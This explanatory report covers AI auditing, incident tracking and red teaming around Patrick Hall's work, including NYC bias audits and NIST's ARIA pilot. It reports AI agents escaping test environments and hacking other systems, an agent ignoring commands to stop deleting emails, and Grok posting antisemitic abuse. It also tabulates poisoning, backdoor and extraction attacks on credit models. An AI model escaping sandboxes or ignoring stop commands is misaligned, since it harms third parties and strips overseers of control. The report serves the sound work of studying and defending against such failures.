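Hiring a law firm also brings legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice, and a related doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Suppose a lender's data scientist emails her manager that the credit model disadvantages Black applicants. The lender may have to hand over that email if applicants sue, but it can often withhold the same analysis if she wrote it at the request of the lender's lawyers to help them give legal advice. Privilege does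 not cover the underlying facts, so the applicants could still obtain the approval records and calculate the disparity themselves. Copying a document to a lawyer also does not automatically make it privileged.

The argument for privilege is that companies look harder for problems when the results will not be used against them. The objection is that the public learns nothing. An applicant cannot see a confidential audit, and the client who pays for it can choose its scope and withhold the findings. The ACLU of Florida wants auditors to be independent of whoever built or deployed the system, and to consult the people it affects. An outside firm such as BNH.AI is separate from its clients but depends on their fees. Not all of its work was secret, since it took part in a published audit of the language model RoBERTa.

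New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for race and sex bias, and to post a summary of the results. BNH.AI carried out some of the first audits and described the difficulties in *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, which the IAPP published shortly before enforcement began in July 2023. Vendors had no duty to cooperate, and the rules did not specify how many years of data to use or set a pass mark.

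Missing data was a subtler problem, because employers more often know the sex and race of candidates who reached an interview. In an invented example, a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, an adverse impact ratio of 0.60. The employer knows the sex of everyone who passed but only half of those who failed. The auditor therefore sees 30 of 65 women and 50 of 75 men passing and calculates a ratio of 0.69, which makes the tool look fairer than it is even though nobody has cheated.

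Compliance was also poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool the law covers, but outsiders can't easily check this. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. After a critical audit of the law, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned employers to expect more investigations and penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Hall appears to have said little in public about the New York rules. The firm's experience suggests that publishing results is of little use unless somebody also controls the data and checks who has to publish.

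### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database makes some failures public even if the company does not disclose them. Its founders modeled it on aviation, where investigators record accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. Anyone can submit a report, often a news story, and editors group reports on the same event under one incident ID. Hall provides strategic leadership for the database's board, and the site describes him as a leading contributor of reports. He uses the database in his teaching and called it "anything from hilarious to horrifying".

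The database's size is easy to misstate because one event can produce many reports. In July 2020, *For when artificial intelligence goes awry incident response plans*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, cited 1,000 recorded incidents. According to the database, its initial set contained more than 1,000 *reports*. The 2023 IAPP article gave the number of separate incidents as a little over 560. By the end of July 2026, the database's incident IDs had reached 1618.

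The last 148 of those were added in May, June and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups. The largest were scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), errors in legal and other formal records (19), and robots and vehicles (18). Atherton, the lead editor, warned readers not to treat these counts as frequencies. Many of the entries concern Kosovo, for example, because he saw reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press for more. Some of the events were years old. The site credits him with submitting 902 new incidents, against 93 for the next named contributor, so the record depends heavily on what one person reads.

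Even a complete list of reported harms would not give a failure rate, which requires knowing how often people used each system. If one robotaxi company has ten incidents in 10 million rides and another has two in 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but a rate 20 times as high. The database rarely includes the number of rides.

Visible harms are also more likely to be reported. A car in a flooded road makes the news, but an applicant wrongly refused by a credit model may never know. Only five of the 148 new IDs fell under jobs, pricing and profiling. The high-stakes decisions that Hall has spent most of his career on are therefore among the hardest for the database to capture, and confidential audits help keep them out. The record is better for showing that a kind of failure can happen and for giving companies realistic scenarios to rehearse.

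### Hall on hype, regulation and chatbots

Hall thinks hype is one reason companies fail to prepare. He told Pondering AI that machine learning is nearly always "just software", and found it mind-boggling that organisations test other critical software for years while letting data scientists deploy models as fast as they like. He would put safety first, then legality, then real-world performance, and then performance on test data.

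He is also sceptical of warnings of catastrophe. In *Recent Shakeup at OpenAI*, a George Washington University notice for journalists dated November 27, 2023, he said that arguments between AI "doomers" and "boomers" got in the way of managing actual risks. He said the problem with current AI was "not that it will destroy the world" but risks such as disinformation, hacking, privacy violations, surveillance, errors, over-reliance and unsafe autonomous vehicles.

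This shaped his view of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024. Soon afterwards, in Straight Arrow News' *California effort to regulate AI fails*, Hall praised the bill's mandatory testing, enforcement powers, whistleblower protections and kill switch. He mostly dismissed the industry's complaint about innovation as an excuse. But he objected that the bill concentrated on a few large models and on catastrophes, which he called "pie-in-the-sky sci-fi fantasies", when AI was already harming consumers and democratic institutions.

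Hall preferred the EU AI Act because it covers many uses of AI and imposes heavier duties on riskier ones, though he expected it to stifle innovation somewhat. He thought the United States would eventually need a similar law, probably along with a general privacy law. In the meantime, he recommended starting from existing rules for consumer finance, hiring and medical devices. Hiring rules can fail too, as New York's did, but he may have been thinking more of the established federal law on employment discrimination.

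Google cut back its AI Overviews in May 2024 after the search summaries told people to put glue on pizza. George Washington University's *Google Scales Back Use of AI in Search Results After Glaring Mistakes* (2024) offered Hall to reporters as an expert but quoted no opinion from him. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse after it was given a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Hall said he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. He said language models do not precisely understand their instructions and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". He also pointed to many similar incidents before late 2022.

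*MechaHitler*, a video from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls the same event a "warning shot". It reports that xAI was supposed to have staff monitoring Grok around the clock after an earlier scandal, yet nobody noticed the change at first. That supports Hall's case for monitoring and rehearsal, and suggests that a promise to monitor is worth little by itself.

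### Dangers with no track record

The main argument against Hall's priorities is that past incidents are a poor guide to new dangers. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described SB 1047 as protection against people using AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, or automate crime. For some of these harms, society would not want to wait for a first incident before acting. A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a disaster has not happened in 1,000 comparable uses, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a risk that size would produce no disasters in 1,000 uses about 5% of the time. Even that estimate would not apply to a much more capable model, because its uses would not be comparable.

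Hall's own measure, materiality, allows for this, since an unlikely disaster can outrank a common nuisance if its impact is large enough. But nobody has a reliable probability for such a disaster to use in the formula. Hall gives more weight to harms for which there is evidence, which is sensible for a lender but riskier for a company building systems with new abilities.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. In December, Reuters also cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law, which Hall praised for its breadth, does not cover developers' first tests of a dangerous ability.

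In the disclosures, AI agents themselves broke into other systems. Hall's 2023 list included hacking, but the entries were for people abusing AI to hack and for attacks on AI systems. The disclosures do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss the safety tests in SB 1047 as science fiction. The incident record also contained an early sign that a stop command may not work. Atherton's roundup includes a February 2026 report of an agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop.

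The 2020 definition of an incident covers these escapes because it does not require an attacker or an unexpected event. The checklists fit them less well because they separate failures of the company's AI from attacks, mostly on that AI, while an agent's escape is both a failure for its developer and an attack on someone else. A plan for such agents would also have to specify who warns the victim and how staff cut off a system that does not respond to commands.

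## Red teaming: from credit models to chatbots

Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, can find some failures before an incident plan is needed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war games, from which it later spread to computer security. Hall has worked on red teaming for both credit models and chatbots. Someone who attacks a credit model usually wants a better score or a copy of the model, so testers can easily tell whether an attack worked. With a chatbot, testers first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

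### Attacking a credit model

Hall published his first ideas on the subject in 2019, while he was at H2O.ai. In O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, he called himself "no security expert" and kept to traditional predictive models, such as linear and tree-based ones. A synopsis on H2O.ai's blog, *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019), sorted the attacks into about five kinds. Applied to a lender, they look roughly like this:

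| Attack | What the attacker does | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alters training records so that the finished model favours certain people | Let no single employee control the data, the model and its launch |
| Backdoor | Hides a rule that approves an unusual combination of inputs | Review changes to the code and look for combinations no real customer would have |
| Model extraction | Queries the model many times and trains a copy on the answers | Identify users and limit their queries |
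| Adversarial example | Changes a few inputs until a refusal becomes an approval | Test how sharply the score moves and verify what applicants state |
| Impersonation | Copies the details of somebody the model approves | Check identity and look for near-identical applications |

The synopsis describes a hypothetical data poisoner who takes a job at a small, disorganised lender. Poisoning the data is harder at a bank where different people build and check a model, so the independence Hall recommends for validation also improves security.

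Later that year, Hall and Burt wrote *Warning Signs* (2019), a Future of Privacy Forum report, with the privacy specialists Stalla-Bourdillon and Leong. It warned that machine learning creates privacy and security problems that are hard to prevent in practice. Some attacks, such as extraction, can leak information about the model or the people in its training data, while others, such as poisoning, change how the model behaves.

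In the textbook chapter *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, Hall, Curtis and colleagues apply these ideas by attacking two gradient boosting models, to learn what hackers might try and prepare defences. They trained one model in the standard way and the other with constraints and strong L2 regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the model's internal values. The 2025 Japanese edition, *高リスク分野のための機械学習*, describes the comparison as a test of whether transparency and regularisation work as defences. Hall and colleagues then try extraction and adversarial examples, the attacks they consider most likely from an outsider who can query the model but not see inside it.

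It is fairly easy to see why regularisation might help. A boosting model adds up values from the end points, or leaves, of its trees. In the simplest version, the value of a leaf is

w = S / (n + λ),

where n is the number of customers who reach the leaf, S is the sum of the model's current errors on them, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose four customers reach a leaf and their errors add up to 2. With no penalty, the leaf adds 2/4 = 0.5 to the score. With λ = 16, it adds 2/20 = 0.1. For a leaf with 400 customers and errors of 200, the same penalty only lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.48. The penalty therefore mostly weakens patterns that rest on a handful of records, which are the ones an insider could most easily plant.

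Monotonic constraints also prevent applicants from gaining by appearing to pay later. Applicants can still gain by overstating their income, so the lender has to check it. A simpler model may also be easier to copy, which is a reason to limit queries even when the model is readable. The book's chapter *Security for Machine Learning* therefore recommends red teaming, security audits, and bug bounties that reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

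### Moving to language

In 2022 BNH.AI worked with IQT Labs, part of a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, on an audit of RoBERTa, a language model Facebook released in 2019. Developers adapt RoBERTa to different tasks, such as finding people's names in documents, so an auditor has to choose one task before testing for bias.

The adverse impact ratio from lending can be adapted to such a task. In an invented example, testers put names from two languages into the same sentences, and the software finds 95% of the names from one language and 70% from the other. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74, and an analyst who relied on the software would overlook more people from the second group. But the four-fifths threshold, which comes from hiring, would mean little here. The result would also apply only to finding names, so using the same underlying model to sort complaints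 would require a separate test.

### Matching the tests to the risk

Chatbots have even more uses, and few organisations can test all of them thoroughly. Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, propose spending more on the riskier systems:

- Low-risk systems get model testing only, which means running standard benchmarks and can be largely automated.
- Medium-risk systems also get red teaming by people.
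- High-risk systems get both, plus structured experiments and human feedback.

To judge the risk, an organisation rates the likelihood and impact of an incident on five-point scales adapted from older NIST guidance on computer security. Suppose a hospital's chatbot could give several patients dangerously wrong advice. The hospital expects this to happen between one and ten times a year, which counts as moderate likelihood. The impact is very high, the rating for multiple severe or catastrophic effects. Together, these ratings put the incident in Tier 2, or high risk.

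The table gives more weight to impact than materiality does. On the scheme's numerical scale, moderate scores 5 and very high scores 10, so multiplying likelihood by impact gives 5 × 10 = 50 for the hospital. An incident with very high likelihood and moderate impact also scores 50, but the table puts it in Tier 3, or moderate risk. The extra weight on impact seems sensible when the severe outcome is a death and the moderate one is an inconvenience. It also partly answers the objection that Hall neglects rare disasters, though their likelihood is still a guess.

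The table has five tiers and the testing advice has three levels. Going by the labels, Tiers 1 and 2 would be high risk, Tier 3 medium, and Tiers 4 and 5 low. On that reading, organizations in Tiers 1 and 2, such as the hospital, have to run experiments with people, which are the most expensive tests, while a company in Tier 3 can stop at red teaming.

The scheme is also circular, because an organisation chooses its tests according to its estimate of the risk but may need the tests to make a good estimate. If it wrongly rates a chatbot as low risk, it will run only benchmarks and may never discover the mistake. A short round of red teaming before assigning the tier would help guard against this and take fairly little effort.

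Hall and Atherton based their list of risks on the draft of NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, which extends the AI RMF. NIST published the final version in July 2024 with 12 risks, including confabulation (fluent but false statements), data privacy, and information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The profile lists actions an organisation could take, and Hall and Atherton add ways to rank the risks and choose tests. They also match NIST's risks to categories that banks already use, placing confabulation under model risk, among others. These matches may be more useful now that SR 26-2 leaves generative AI out of the banking guidance. They acknowledge an important gap in the scheme, which has no method for turning test results into estimates of business losses.

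### NIST's pilot

NIST tried model testing, red teaming and field testing together in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal, and planning a trip.

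These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. According to the NIST (2025) pilot report, a spoiler represented information a system should withhold, such as personal data or dangerous material. Ignoring a dietary restriction represented the risks of personalisation, including bias, and inventing a landmark represented confident falsehoods in general. Using harmless tasks made it safer to recruit the public, but a chatbot that reveals spoilers may still protect medical records well.

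In model testing, NIST used a fixed set of prompts, with three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. Red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their guardrails, the rules on what they should share and withhold. A chatbot could break a rule by withholding permitted information or by sharing prohibited information. Field testers asked the chatbots their own questions about programmes, meals or trips, then filled in a questionnaire.

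Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, ran the public red teaming in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) based its scores on questionnaires from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert annotations of 196 sessions.

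They converted every answer and annotation to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and combined them in a "measurement tree" so that a reader can trace the overall score back to its parts. For the meal planner's scripted test, annotators' ratings on five items were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, an average of 6.30. For red teaming and field testing, the tree averages the experts' score with the testers' own. The overall score is the highest of the three results.

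| Type of test | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task, and the scores have no margins of error. Comparing the rows is more informative. Red teaming gave the highest score for the travel planner, field testing for television, and scripted prompts for the meal planner. The samples are too small to show which method is best, but the results support using more than one. They also suggest that benchmarks are not always the weakest test, since the meal planner's problems were most visible with scripted prompts.

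The meal planner also shows how much the method of combining scores matters. Its overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted test, which had a small sample, whereas averaging the three results would give 4.16. Taking the maximum makes it harder to overlook a bad result among good ones, but it also lets one small, unusual test determine the overall score. NIST's Mark Przybocki said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number was often insufficient to describe performance, which is a good reason to read the whole tree.

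Testers and expert annotators sometimes disagreed about the same chatbot. In the television field test, the testers' score for spoilers was 0.0, while the annotators' score for guardrail violations was 3.26. One likely reason is that the annotators also counted permitted information that the chatbot withheld, which the testers' question did not cover. Testers may also fail to recognise a spoiler for a series they haven't seen. Before calibration, the annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and could not decide in another 111. Of the 267 calibrated judgments, 49 (18%) were violations. This percentage does not estimate how often ordinary users would meet a violation, because some of the testers were trying to cause one.

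After the tests were over, NIST also decided which questions would count towards the scores. In future, it plans to choose them during the design phase, which would make it harder for the evaluators' preferences to influence the result.

Hall helped design ARIA and report its results. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (2024), which he wrote with Schwartz, Waters and others, sets out the three types of test. NIST lists him under his full name, Johnston Patrick Hall, as one of the pilot report's eight authors, and he is second author of *Branching Out*. NIST's publications page also names him as a co-author of a September 2026 manual for planning similar evaluations. The accounts of how well the method worked therefore come largely from people who developed it, and no outside group has yet provided the kind of independent check that Hall expects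 for a bank's models.

### Effects that appear only in use

*Reality Check* (2025), by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, makes the case for field testing. It has 20 authors, including Hall, and distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the later effects of people using it. For example, a bank might use a chatbot to explain why loan applications were refused. A benchmark can check whether the explanations are accurate, and a red team can find out whether the chatbot will reveal another customer's details. Neither would necessarily show that applicants treat the explanation as final and stop appealing. Given how important Hall considers appeals, this would be a serious failure even if everything the chatbot wrote was true.

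Most of the paper's criticism is of benchmarks. Developers can tune models to a known test, and a model's training data may already contain the questions. Benchmarks also usually score single answers, so they miss how people interpret and act on a long exchange. The paper recommends red teaming alongside field testing, because red teamers can find a failure and field testers can show how often it happens in normal use.

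Feffer and colleagues are more sceptical of red teaming, and asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether it was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them. They found that companies used the term for exercises with very different purposes, methods and consequences, and argued that offering it as an answer to every risk came close to theatre. Kennedy and colleagues, who favour public red teaming, agree that it is no silver bullet. They add that in-house teams may lack diversity or use the developer's own categories of harm, and that general lists of risks can be hard to apply in a particular setting. At a follow-up event in October 2024, red teamers drawn from the pilot's 30 highest scorers tested office software and assessed how useful AI 600-1 was for this work.

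Later research suggests that the problem starts with the test material. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate red-teaming datasets, which are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They concluded that the practitioners' view of risk led them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Some harms develop over several turns or depend on language and culture, so a list of single English prompts will miss them.

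The banking idea of effective challenge is a reasonable way to tell useful red teaming from red teaming done for show. A red team needs the competence to find serious faults, incentives to report them, and enough influence to delay a launch. ARIA could provide the competence but not the influence, because NIST sets no pass mark and the programme does not certify products. Companies that use ARIA's methods would have to decide in advance what result would stop a release.

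Field testing has its own weaknesses, and the pilot fell well short of what *Reality Check* describes. Schwartz and colleagues want repeated sessions over days or weeks, random assignment and perhaps thousands of participants, but the pilot's scores came from 19 field testers. With so few testers, a harm that affected none of them could still have a true rate of about 15%. The questionnaire asked how likely testers were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, which is about as close as the pilot came to measuring consequences, but the published scores leave that question out.

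*Reality Check* acknowledges that such studies are also slow and expensive, and that no infrastructure yet exists for studying these later effects. Even feedback from thousands of people would not necessarily show what AI does to employment or democracy. NIST published its pilot report in November 2025, about a year after the red teaming, and a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks cannot wait that long. The company could get some of the same evidence by releasing the chatbot to a small group first and watching complaints, overrides and appeals. This is cheaper, but the people in the group may not know they are part of a test, and they lack the protections of a formal study.

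Agents make these choices harder. A red team testing an agent has to track what the agent does in other software as well as what it writes. A realistic field test would let the agent act on somebody's email or bank account, so a failure could cause the harm the testers wanted to prevent. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agentic systems, with comments open until December 18.
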